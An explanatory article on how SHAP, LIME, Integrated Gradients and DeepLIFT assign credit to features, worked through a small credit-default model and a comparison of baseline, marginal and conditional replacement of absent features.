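# Why SHAP, LIME, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients struggle with grouped features, custom resampling and masking

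## How SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT assign credit

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model, such as its output for one loan applicant, medical scan or sentence. An attribution tool gives each input feature a number, called its attribution, that represents the feature's share of the model's output. The number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu, where a patient's sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. These explanations are post hoc, meaning that they come after training and don't change the model.

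That paper introduced LIME. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and SHAP followed in 2017. Computing attributions with any of the four requires deciding what counts as one feature and what the model receives in place of a feature treated as absent. Users change these choices when they group related columns, supply a different sample of data or blank out part of an image. The attributions then change, even though the model and the case stay the same. Why they change, and by how much, depends on how each tool calculates them.

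### Why every tool compares the input with something else

A feature's share of a model's output is defined only relative to an alternative value of that feature. Suppose a model multiplies income by 3, and an applicant has an income of 50. Income accounts for 150 points of the score compared with an income of zero, but 30 points compared with an income of 40. Both figures are correct, and the model doesn't determine which one the user wants. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this to the way people assign blame, since calling something a cause implies a comparison with its absence.

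The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a feature moves very slightly. Using it avoids the comparison, but it fails to credit the right features where the model's output has levelled off. Once a prediction is nearly certain, small changes to the input barely affect it, so every feature has a gradient close to zero, including the ones that made the prediction certain.

All four tools compare the model's output for one input with a reference output. The *explained input* is the one whose prediction the tool is explaining. *Replacement values* stand in for the features that a tool treats as absent. They can come from a *baseline*, which is one fixed input (the DeepLIFT paper calls this the reference), or from *background data*, a set of rows over which the tool averages the model's output. A *mask* is a list of zeros and ones that records which features keep their own values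 and which take replacement values. The *reference output* is the model's output for the baseline or its average output over the background data. Attributions satisfy *completeness* if they add up to the output for the explained input minus the reference output.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how it is divided among the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, illustrates this with a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁x₂, and the input (1, 1). Against the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. Against the baseline (1, 0), it gives x₁ 0 and x₂ 1, because only x₂ differs from the baseline. Both attributions are correctly computed and sum to 1, as completeness requires.

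### A credit model with three features

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, use a model that is small enough to work through by hand with all four tools. It predicts the probability that a borrower will default:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = sigmoid(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−y), maps any number y to a probability between 0 and 1. The input y is called the logit and is the log-odds of that probability. The first two features measure past-due debt, such as the number of late payments and the amount owed on them. The third is a protective factor, such as an external credit score. The baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the explained input is (2, 2, 2).

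Three features have eight possible masks. A *value function*, v(S), gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With a single baseline, features in S keep the value 2 and the others take the baseline value, 0.

| Features present (S) | Input to the model | Logit | v(S), rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | −10 | 0 |
| {1} | (2, 0, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| {2} | (0, 2, 0) | 10 | 1 |
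| {3} | (0, 0, 2) | −30 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | (2, 2, 0) | 30 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | (2, 0, 2) | −10 | 0 |
| {2, 3} | (0, 2, 2) | −10 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (2, 2, 2) | 10 | 1 |

The rounding is harmless because every output lies within 0.00005 of 0 or 1. Either past-due measure alone makes default almost certain, and the protective factor can offset one of them but not both. A tool with completeness must assign credits that add up to exactly 1, the difference between the outputs in the last row and the first. The gradient doesn't help here because at (2, 2, 2) it is only about 0.0005 in size for each of the three features.

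### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations. It borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the features are the players and v(S) is the payoff that the set S earns. Imagine the features arriving one at a time, in random order. Each one receives the change in output that occurs when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. As a formula, for feature i among M features:

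φᵢ = Σ [ s! (M − s − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which the features in S, and no others, come before i. With three features, it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both other features.

For the first past-due measure, the sets S are {}, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}, which gives

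φ₁ = 1/3 × (1 − 0) + 1/6 × (1 − 1) + 1/6 × (0 − 0) + 1/3 × (1 − 0) = 2/3.

The second past-due measure plays the same role and also gets 2/3. For the protective factor, the sets are {}, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}:

φ₃ = 1/3 × (0 − 0) + 1/6 × (0 − 1) + 1/6 × (0 − 1) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) = −1/3.

The three values add up to 1, and such values always add up to the difference between the output with all the features and the output with none. In any one order of arrival, adding the features one at a time takes the output from one end of that difference to the other, so the changes sum to the full difference. Averaging the changes over the orders keeps that sum the same.

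Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The first is completeness, which they call local accuracy. The second is that a feature already missing from the input gets zero attribution. The third, consistency, is that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features do, its attribution must not fall. This theorem is the main reason for SHAP's standing, but it takes the value function v(S) as given, so someone still has to choose how to replace absent features. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the expected output given the features that are present, which is conditional replacement. To make computation easier, they then proposed drawing the absent features independently of the present ones, which is marginal replacement.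 The theorem holds for either. It also leaves open whether the players are single features or groups, and *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the same formula to whole groups.

The formula is also expensive. With M features there are 2 to the power M masks, which is more than a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, turns the calculation into a regression. It picks a number of masks, finds the model's output for each, and fits a linear function of the mask,

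g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M,

where each z is 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The fit minimises squared error, and a mask with k features present has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. For the empty mask and the full mask the weight is infinite, so KernelSHAP treats those two as constraints: φ₀ must equal the reference output, and all the coefficients together must equal the output for the explained input. The second constraint is completeness. Lundberg and Lee showed that with these weights, and with every mask in the regression, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

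In the credit model, the remaining six masks all have the same weight, 1/3, and the best fit under the constraints is again 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The fit is poor, missing all six outputs by exactly one third. It is too low for the single features and too high for the pairs. For example, the linear function gives 2/3 instead of 1 for {1}, 4/3 instead of 1 for {1, 2}, and 1/3 instead of 0 for {1, 3}. Shapley values that solve the division problem exactly can therefore still be a rough description of how the model behaves.

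For models with many features, KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the masks. For up to eight features, the kernelshap package for R computes values that are exact "regarding the selected background data", according to R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP*. The version in the RAPIDS library cuML defaults to 2,048 model evaluations plus two per feature for each prediction it explains.

### LIME

KernelSHAP is a later variant of LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) places KernelSHAP in a general framework where an explanation is a simple function fitted to the model near one input. The variants differ in which altered inputs they use and how much weight they give each one.

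LIME first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise and that can each be on or off. These are words in a text and super-pixels, which are patches of similar adjoining pixels, in an image. LIME then draws random masks, switches off the corresponding parts and runs the model on each altered input. It weights each result by exp(−D²/w²), where D is the altered input's distance from the original and w sets how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers. Ribeiro and colleagues used cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a limited number of parts with Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. It then fits a linear function to the weighted results using only those parts, and the coefficients are the attributions.

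This example applies a simplified version of LIME to the credit model. It uses each of the eight masks once, weights them equally, sets no limit on the number of features, and replaces masked values with zeros from the baseline. The LIME software has different defaults for tabular data, which change the numbers. In this balanced case, a feature's regression coefficient is the average output with the feature present minus the average output with it absent. For x₁, three of the four masks that include it give an output of 1, as does one of the four that leave it out, so the coefficient is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. The coefficient for x₂ is also 1/2. For x₃, the average is 1/4 with the feature present and 3/4 with it absent, so the coefficient is −1/2.

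These add up to 1/2, whereas a complete method's attributions would add up to 1. The fitted line also has an intercept of 1/4, so it predicts 1/4 for the baseline, where the model gives 0, and 3/4 for the explained input, where the model gives 1. LIME doesn't require the line to match the model at those two points, and its attributions are not complete in general. Lundberg and Lee criticize LIME for this, pointing out that it uses weights chosen by rule of thumb and that attributions from such weights must violate completeness, consistency or both.

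LIME, however, aims for a line that tracks the model near one input, rather than an exact accounting of the model's output. A visible gap between the two is a useful warning that no line fits well there. Ribeiro and colleagues say that a user can estimate the quality of the fit from the sampled inputs and report it. They also concede that there is some behaviour no choice of weights can capture. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which switching patches on and off cannot reveal.

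### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients rescues the gradient by collecting it along a route. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the explained input x, records the gradient at each point, averages, and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

In practice, a sum over a limited number of points replaces the integral, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 gradient calls. The method needs a model that has gradients, as most neural networks do. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) points out that models made of decision trees, which are common in lending, don't have usable gradients because their outputs jump from one value to the next.

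The three features of the credit model rise together along the path from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 2). At a fraction α of the way, each equals 2α and the logit is −10 + 20α. The gradient for x₁ is 10 times the slope of the sigmoid at that logit. Its integral over α from 0 to 1 is 10/20 × [sigmoid(10) − sigmoid(−10)], which rounds to 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x₁ an attribution of 1. The calculation for x₂ is identical. The gradient for x₃ has the opposite sign, so its attribution is −1.

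So the attributions are 1, 1 and −1, and they are complete because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the route, the features' contributions sum to the rate at which the output is changing, and adding up that rate from start to finish gives the total change. The same argument works for any smooth route between the two points, though a different route would divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by proving that, among methods that follow a single route, only the straight-line method always treats interchangeable features alike.

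### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) also avoids the flat gradient, but by taking one large step from baseline to input. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) run a neural network on the explained input and again on the baseline, and record the difference between each unit's two values. They then pass credit for the difference in output backwards through the network, layer by layer. The credit assigned to each unit's inputs must add up to that unit's own difference. This rule, called summation-to-delta, gives completeness when carried through to the input layer.

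For a linear unit, DeepLIFT calculates an input's contribution as its weight times its difference from the baseline. For a nonlinear unit, such as a sigmoid, the Rescale rule divides the output's difference from its baseline value by the input's difference and uses the ratio as a multiplier. This multiplier is like a gradient, but it covers the whole distance from the baseline instead of a single point. To reach features several layers down, DeepLIFT takes the product of the multipliers along each path and sums over the paths, which takes one backward pass for all features.

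In the credit model, the logit moves from −10 to 10, a difference of 20. The linear rule splits this into 20 for x₁, 20 for x₂ and −20 for x₃. The sigmoid's output moves from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1/20. Multiplying by this gives attributions of 1, 1 and −1, the same as Integrated Gradients.

The agreement is exact whenever a model consists of one such curve on top of a weighted sum. Both methods then split the change in output in proportion to each feature's part in the change of the logit. In deeper networks they can part ways, because DeepLIFT depends on how a network carries out its calculation as well as on what it calculates. Two small networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, are enough to see it:

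- Network A computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).
- Network B computes ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

Networks A and B return the same output for every input. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 in network A, but 2 and −1 in network B. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. Sundararajan and colleagues regard DeepLIFT's dependence on internal structure as a serious defect, since two training runs can produce the same function through different internal computations. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP does not have this defect.

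DeepLIFT has a second rule for nonlinear units, RevealCancel, which Shrikumar and colleagues added because Rescale can hide a feature whose effect another feature cancels. RevealCancel bundles the positive and negative contributions to a unit separately, then computes Shapley values with the two bundles as players. In the credit model, the positive bundle moves the logit by 40 and the negative one by −20. In either order, the positive bundle takes the output from 0 to 1 and the negative bundle changes nothing. The two past-due measures therefore get 1/2 each and the protective factor gets 0, so the choice of rule within DeepLIFT matters as much as the choice of tool.

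### Why one model and one baseline give three answers

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (SHAP) | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues print only the sums for the two past-due measures, 1.33 for Shapley values and 2.00 for Integrated Gradients, and these match.

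In this example, SHAP and LIME both use the change in the model's output when a feature is added to each of the four possible combinations of the other features. They differ only in how much weight they give each combination.

| Other features already present | Effect of adding x₁ | Effect of adding x₃ | Weight in SHAP | Weight in LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| the first of the two | 0 | −1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
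| the second of the two | 0 | −1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The protective factor matters only when exactly one past-due measure is present. SHAP gives those two situations a third of the total weight and LIME gives them half, hence −1/3 and −1/2. (Game theorists know the equal-weight version as the Banzhaf value.)

Of the eight masked inputs in the table, Integrated Gradients passes through only the first and last. If the eight inputs are the corners of a cube, Shapley values average over routes along its edges, changing one feature at a time, while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal between those two corners, changing all three features together. Nearly all of the output's rise from 0 to 1 happens around the midpoint of the diagonal, where the three features have equally strong effects, two raising the output and one lowering it, so their attributions are 1, 1 and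 −1.

Neither route is uniquely correct. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, compare the two on the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, whose smaller value sets the output, while Shapley values give 1/2 to each feature. They call the preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", but they object on practical grounds that Shapley values use corners that mix the input with the baseline, and these mixtures may look like nothing the model saw in training.

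It is less clear how often the choice matters in practice. Feng and colleagues proved that, with a single baseline, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree for any model that adds up separate effects of its features, and for plain products of features. The methods differ for other interactions, such as f = x₁x₂². With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), Shapley values give each feature 1/2, while Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. Feng and colleagues found modest differences in their simulations with neural networks and concluded that users can choose between the methods based on convenience. The credit model is a harsher test, because its output jumps from one extreme to the other, and the protective factor's attribution triples in size from one method to the other.

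The gap closes if the tools explain the logit instead of the probability. The logit is a weighted sum, so all four methods give 20, 20 and −20. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend this for DeepLIFT because, once a sigmoid is saturated, a feature can contribute more to the logit yet receive less credit. In their example, the logit is the sum of two features that both start from zero. When x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, x₁ gets 0.5. When both are 100, x₁ gets only 0.25, although its contribution to the logit has doubled. SHAP's KernelExplainer explains the model's raw output unless the user asks for log-odds, so two analysts with the same model can use different settings without knowing it. Explaining the logit also has drawbacks. Each past-due measure gets 20 points, even though 10 would take the borrower from near-certain repayment to a 50% chance of default, and few loan officers think in log-odds.

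None of these numbers measures how the output would change if a single fact about the borrower changed. Setting the protective factor x₃ back to 0 leaves the model's output at 1, even though an attribution of −1 seems to mean that removing the factor would raise the predicted probability by 1. Removing either past-due measure alone takes the output from 1 to 0.

### What counts as a feature, and as an absent one

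The worked example used three columns as its features and represented an absent feature with a zero. A user of the software has to choose or accept both settings. As the SHAP documentation explains, SHAP uses zeros for absent features when the background data consists of zeros. Other background data supply other values. The usual starting points differ considerably between tools.

| Tool | One feature | An absent feature |
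|---|---|---|
| SHAP (KernelSHAP) | One column of a data table | Takes values from the user's background data; the tool averages the output over the rows |
| LIME | One word of a text, or one super-pixel of an image | The word disappears; the super-pixel turns grey |
| Integrated Gradients | One input number, such as a pixel value or one coordinate of a word's numerical code | Takes its value from the baseline; the authors suggest a black image, or all zeros for text |
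| DeepLIFT | One input number, such as a pixel value | Takes its value from the reference, which the user picks; the authors used zeros for handwritten digits, and average letter frequencies or shuffled sequences for DNA |

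## What it means to remove a feature

A trained model needs a value for every input. The credit model cannot produce an output for a borrower whose protective factor, x₃, is missing, because its formula subtracts 10x₃. An attribution tool therefore has to simulate the absence, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it.

The most literal way to remove a feature is to train a separate model for every subset of features. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists several methods that do this. It requires training many models, and the explanation then describes those models instead of the one that scored the borrower. Most tools keep the original model and replace the removed features' values. *Explaining by Removing* classifies 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behaviour to explain, and how to turn the results into one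 number per feature. KernelSHAP removes features in the same way as the permutation test, an older method that shuffles one column and measures how much the model's errors grow. They differ only in the other two choices.

### Three value functions

Let x be the input being explained, S the set of features that are present and R the rest. The table defines the three common value functions and gives the procedure for each when age is the only feature present.

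| Replacement | v(S) | Procedure when only age is present |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | f(x_S, b_R), where b is the baseline | Fill every other column with the baseline's values and run the model once |
| Marginal | E[ f(x_S, X_R) ] | Paste the person's age into every background row, run the model on each row and average |
| Conditional | E[ f(x_S, X_R), given X_S = x_S ] | Keep only the rows of people of that age, run the model on each row and average |

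*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) expresses all three ways of removing a feature as an average of the model's output, differing only in the distribution of the replacement values. If the features are independent, marginal and conditional replacement give the same result, because knowing someone's age then gives no information about the other columns.

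Marginal replacement usually takes all the absent features from the same row, so a borrowed income and a borrowed education still fit each other, but they may not fit the person's own values. Some methods draw every feature separately, which also changes the total to be divided among the features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example f = x₁x₂, where the two features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The average output is 1/2 if rows stay whole and 1/4 if each feature is drawn separately.

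### A feature that copies another

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference between marginal and conditional replacement with a small example. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The second feature is an exact copy of the first, and both are 0 in half the data and 1 in the other half. The three value functions and the resulting Shapley values for the input (1, 1) are as follows.

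| | Fixed baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v({1}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v({2}) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| v({1, 2}) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of x₁** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Attribution of x₂** | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Marginal and conditional replacement differ only in v({2}), where both keep x₂ = 1. Marginal replacement draws x₁ from all rows, half of which have x₁ = 1. Conditional replacement draws x₁ only from rows with x₂ = 1, all of which have x₁ = 1.

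The conditional result is consistent with the rule that Shapley values give nothing to a player who contributes nothing. The rule applies to contributions to v, and x₂ on its own raises the conditional value from 1/2 to 1. A feature can therefore receive credit even if f doesn't use it.

### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing and colleagues argue that an attribution should report how an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. For example, someone who types a different income into a loan application changes that field and leaves the age field as it was. The income field's contribution is the effect that changes of this kind have on the output.

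Janzing and colleagues follow Judea Pearl's work on causality and write the quantity as E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], the expected output after someone sets the features in S by hand. This breaks the connection between those features and the others, which keep their usual joint distribution. The result is exactly marginal replacement, which Lundberg and Lee had offered as an approximation of the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues consider marginal replacement the right quantity, and efforts to "improve" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional distribution a mistake.

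The argument also assumes that a feature must get zero attribution if changing it never changes f, whatever values the other features have. Sundararajan and Najmi call this axiom Dummy. Fixed baselines and marginal replacement satisfy it, but conditional replacement doesn't. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten available features. Conditional replacement also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. They warn that in a fairness review, this could convince people that a model uses a feature when it doesn't.

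Conditional attributions can also move in the wrong direction. Sundararajan and Najmi take f = 100x + y and a dataset with three equally common rows, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, yet y's attribution is about +16 for the input (1, 0) and about −8 for (1, 1). In these data, x is more likely to be 0 when y = 1, and the resulting drop in the expected output outweighs the one point that y adds.

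### Borrowers who cannot exist

The main objection to marginal replacement is that it makes the model score people who cannot exist. If the applicant is 17 and a background row describes someone with a doctorate, one input will be a 17-year-old with a doctorate. How the data is encoded can make this worse. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that when each occupation has its own yes-or-no column, LIME varies those columns independently and produces people with two occupations or none. Training does not ensure that the model's predictions are sensible for such unrealistic inputs.

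The credit model illustrates how an attribution can depend on them. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of borrower. The two past-due measures are either both 0 or both 2, and the protective factor is 0 or 2 independently of them. The model then gives 1 to everyone with past-due debt and 0 to everyone else. The protective factor never matters, because no borrower has only one past-due measure. The Shapley values for the input (2, 2, 2) are:

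| Replacement | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (0, 0, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| Marginal | 7/24 | 7/24 | −1/12 | 1/2 |
| Conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

The −1/12 comes entirely from made-up borrowers who have one past-due measure but not the other. It is wrong as an account of the predictions the model has made so far, though it is true of the model, whose formula contains −10x₃, and it would matter if such a borrower applied.

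Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this kind of error occurs in a task where they knew the right answer. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five features read the opposite value from the other 15. They trained a model that identified these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give these five features the five largest attributions. Marginal replacement failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional replacement failed far less often.

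Mixing a row of zeros with a row of ones creates new outliers, so the calculation itself produces the outliers it is meant to explain. However, the test suits conditional replacement, because only a broken correlation makes these points unusual, and Frye and colleagues could sample from the exact conditional distributions because they had designed the data.

### Models that agree on every real case

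Unrealistic inputs also make marginal attributions depend on which of several equally good models a lender uses. In the copied-feature example, the model 101x₁ − 100x₂ gives the same output as x₁ on every row that can occur. For the input (1, 1), marginal replacement attributes 50.5 to x₁ and −50 to x₂, while conditional replacement still attributes 1/4 to each.

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, prove that marginal attributions can be unstable, meaning that a change that barely affects predictions on real data can greatly change the attributions. The researchers, who worked at the financial company Discover, point out that this instability can cause trouble for firms that retrain their models regularly.

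Marginal attribution also allows a developer to hide what a model depends on. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to the column that records sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data, but the marginal attribution of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero. The conditional attributions of the two networks were similar. The marginal result is accurate in a narrow sense, since the new network ignores that column, but the network can get much the same information from the other columns.

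Lin and colleagues prove that with conditional replacement, two models that agree on all realistic inputs always receive the same attributions. With a fixed baseline or marginal replacement, only models that agree on every conceivable input have that guarantee. They also find that when features are strongly dependent, conditional attributions can differ more between two nearly identical applicants than baseline or marginal attributions do, because a small change in one kept value can shift the conditional distribution of the removed features.

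### The case for conditional replacement

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) treats v(S) as a guess at the model's output by someone who knows only the features in S. Someone who learns that a borrower has made many late payments will also expect the amount owed to be high, and ignoring that connection makes the guess worse. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the model's average output conditional on the features in S.

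Covert and colleagues use the rules of probability to argue for the same choice. Suppose a model outputs the probability of default given all of a borrower's features. The probability given only some of them is then an average of the model's outputs, weighted by how likely each combination of the missing features is given the known ones. Any other weights would contradict the model's own probabilities.

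If the model is accurate, conditional attributions therefore also measure how much each feature helps to predict the real outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this with a model that used ten yes-or-no features, such as whether someone had taken ecstasy, to predict whether that person had taken LSD. They trained 1,024 further models, one for each subset of the features, and worked out how much each feature added to accuracy on average. The results agreed with the original model's conditional attributions, averaged over the data, so in this case conditional replacement gave the same answer without retraining.

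### Estimating the conditional distribution

In practice, nobody knows the conditional distribution. Filtering the data, as in the table of definitions, works for a few yes-or-no features but fails for continuous ones. An applicant's exact income may appear nowhere else in the data, so once income is known, the only matching row is the applicant's own and v(S) equals the final prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature's value is unique in this way, all features receive equal attributions, whatever the model does. They tried accepting near matches, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the two cut-offs gave different attributions, and they found no clear rule for how loose a match should be.

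Aas and colleagues propose four estimators:

- **Gaussian:** assume that the features follow a joint normal distribution, for which there is an exact formula for the conditional distribution.
- **Gaussian copula:** keep each feature's own observed distribution and use the normal distribution only to describe how the features move together.
- **Empirical:** use the real rows and give more weight to those that are closer to the explained input on the known features. The user or an automatic procedure has to set how quickly the weight falls with distance.
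- **Combined:** use the empirical method when only a few features are known (up to three in their tests) and one of the Gaussian methods otherwise.

The combined method exists because close matches become scarce as the number of known features grows. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider the conditional calculation infeasible for models with many features, and say that nobody had worked out error bounds for the available approximations. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained on many tables, which can make predictions for a new table without further training. The conditional distribution still has to be estimated, so an error in the attribution may come from a second model that the user never sees.

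Experiments haven't settled which value function is more accurate, because each side has used its own definition of the correct answer. Aas and colleagues simulated three normally distributed features and a linear model, and measured error against the exact conditional Shapley values. All their estimators beat ordinary KernelSHAP once the correlation between features passed 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, but found marginal replacement more accurate. They measured error against each feature's coefficient times its difference from its average, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model.

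### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement depends on what the explanation is for. A rejected loan applicant wants to know how this bank's model reached its decision, which calls for marginal replacement. A biologist who uses a model to find out which genes affect a disease cares about the genes, and any model that fits the data would do, so conditional replacement is the better choice.

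The lending experiment used a logistic regression trained on data from the loan company LendingClub. Each applicant's features were ranked by attribution, then set to their average values one at a time, starting at the top of the list. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was inevitable, because in a logistic regression, moving one feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's marginal attribution. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature without affecting any other, which is true of an application form but often not of a person's finances.

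For the biological case, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated cluster and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, because it still credited the ignored genes. However, when they replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, which spreads its weights across correlated genes, marginal attributions spread the credit as well. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore sometimes change the model instead of the value function.

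Conditional replacement can give credit to a feature that isn't an input to the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, it received credit and the other four received less. They suggest using this to detect models that rely on a sensitive feature indirectly, although they note that a simple check of correlations can also find inputs that act as proxies for it. A bank that used this method to explain a refusal could name a factor that its model doesn't use as an input.

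Choosing the method by purpose is sensible, but some purposes need both. An auditor looking for sex discrimination needs to know whether the model responds to the column that records sex, which marginal replacement can answer. The auditor also needs to know whether predictions vary with sex because of other columns, and a marginal attribution of zero for the sex column does not rule this out.

### Causal knowledge and other compromises

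Neither value function depends on why two features are related. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) sets features by hand, as Janzing and colleagues do, but lets each change affect whatever that feature influences in the real world. If x₂ causes x₁ in the copied-feature example, setting x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal 1, and each feature gets 1/4. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, so x₂ gets 0.

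Asymmetric Shapley values instead use causal knowledge to exclude every order of arrival in which an effect comes before its cause. If x₂ causes x₁, combining this with conditional replacement gives the whole 1/2 to x₂ and nothing to x₁, even though x₁ is the only feature in the formula. Both methods require the user to know what causes what, which is hard in a credit file with hundreds of columns.

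Other proposals try to avoid unrealistic inputs while still explaining what the model computes. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) still sets features by hand but evaluates the model only on inputs that resemble the data. In 2019, Blöbaum and Minorics had joined Janzing in arguing for marginal replacement. They now accept that marginal attributions are sensitive to model behaviour that may be irrelevant in practice, but they still call conditional attributions misleading.

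*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so unlikely inputs count for little. The attributions add up to the difference between two density-weighted outputs rather than the difference between two predictions. A feature the model ignores can receive credit if it affects how likely the input is.

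### When the software chooses

Many users never make this choice themselves. TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, originally had its own rule for absent features. Where a tree splits on an absent feature, this "path-dependent" version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Sundararajan and Najmi could not tell from the published description what distribution this assumed. Scott Lundberg, who developed the method, told them by email that it was "the distribution generated by the tree".

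That distribution depends on how the tree is laid out, and it is neither the marginal nor the conditional one. Suppose x₂ now agrees with x₁ in only 90% of rows, and two trees compute f = x₁. Tree A splits only on x₁. Tree B splits on x₂ first and then on x₁ in both branches. For the input (1, 1), path-dependent TreeSHAP gives x₁ 0.5 and x₂ 0 in tree A, which is the marginal answer. In tree B it gives them 0.3 and 0.2, which is the conditional answer. The trees return the same output for every input, so path-dependent TreeSHAP has the same defect as DeepLIFT: its attributions depend on how the model carries out its calculation.

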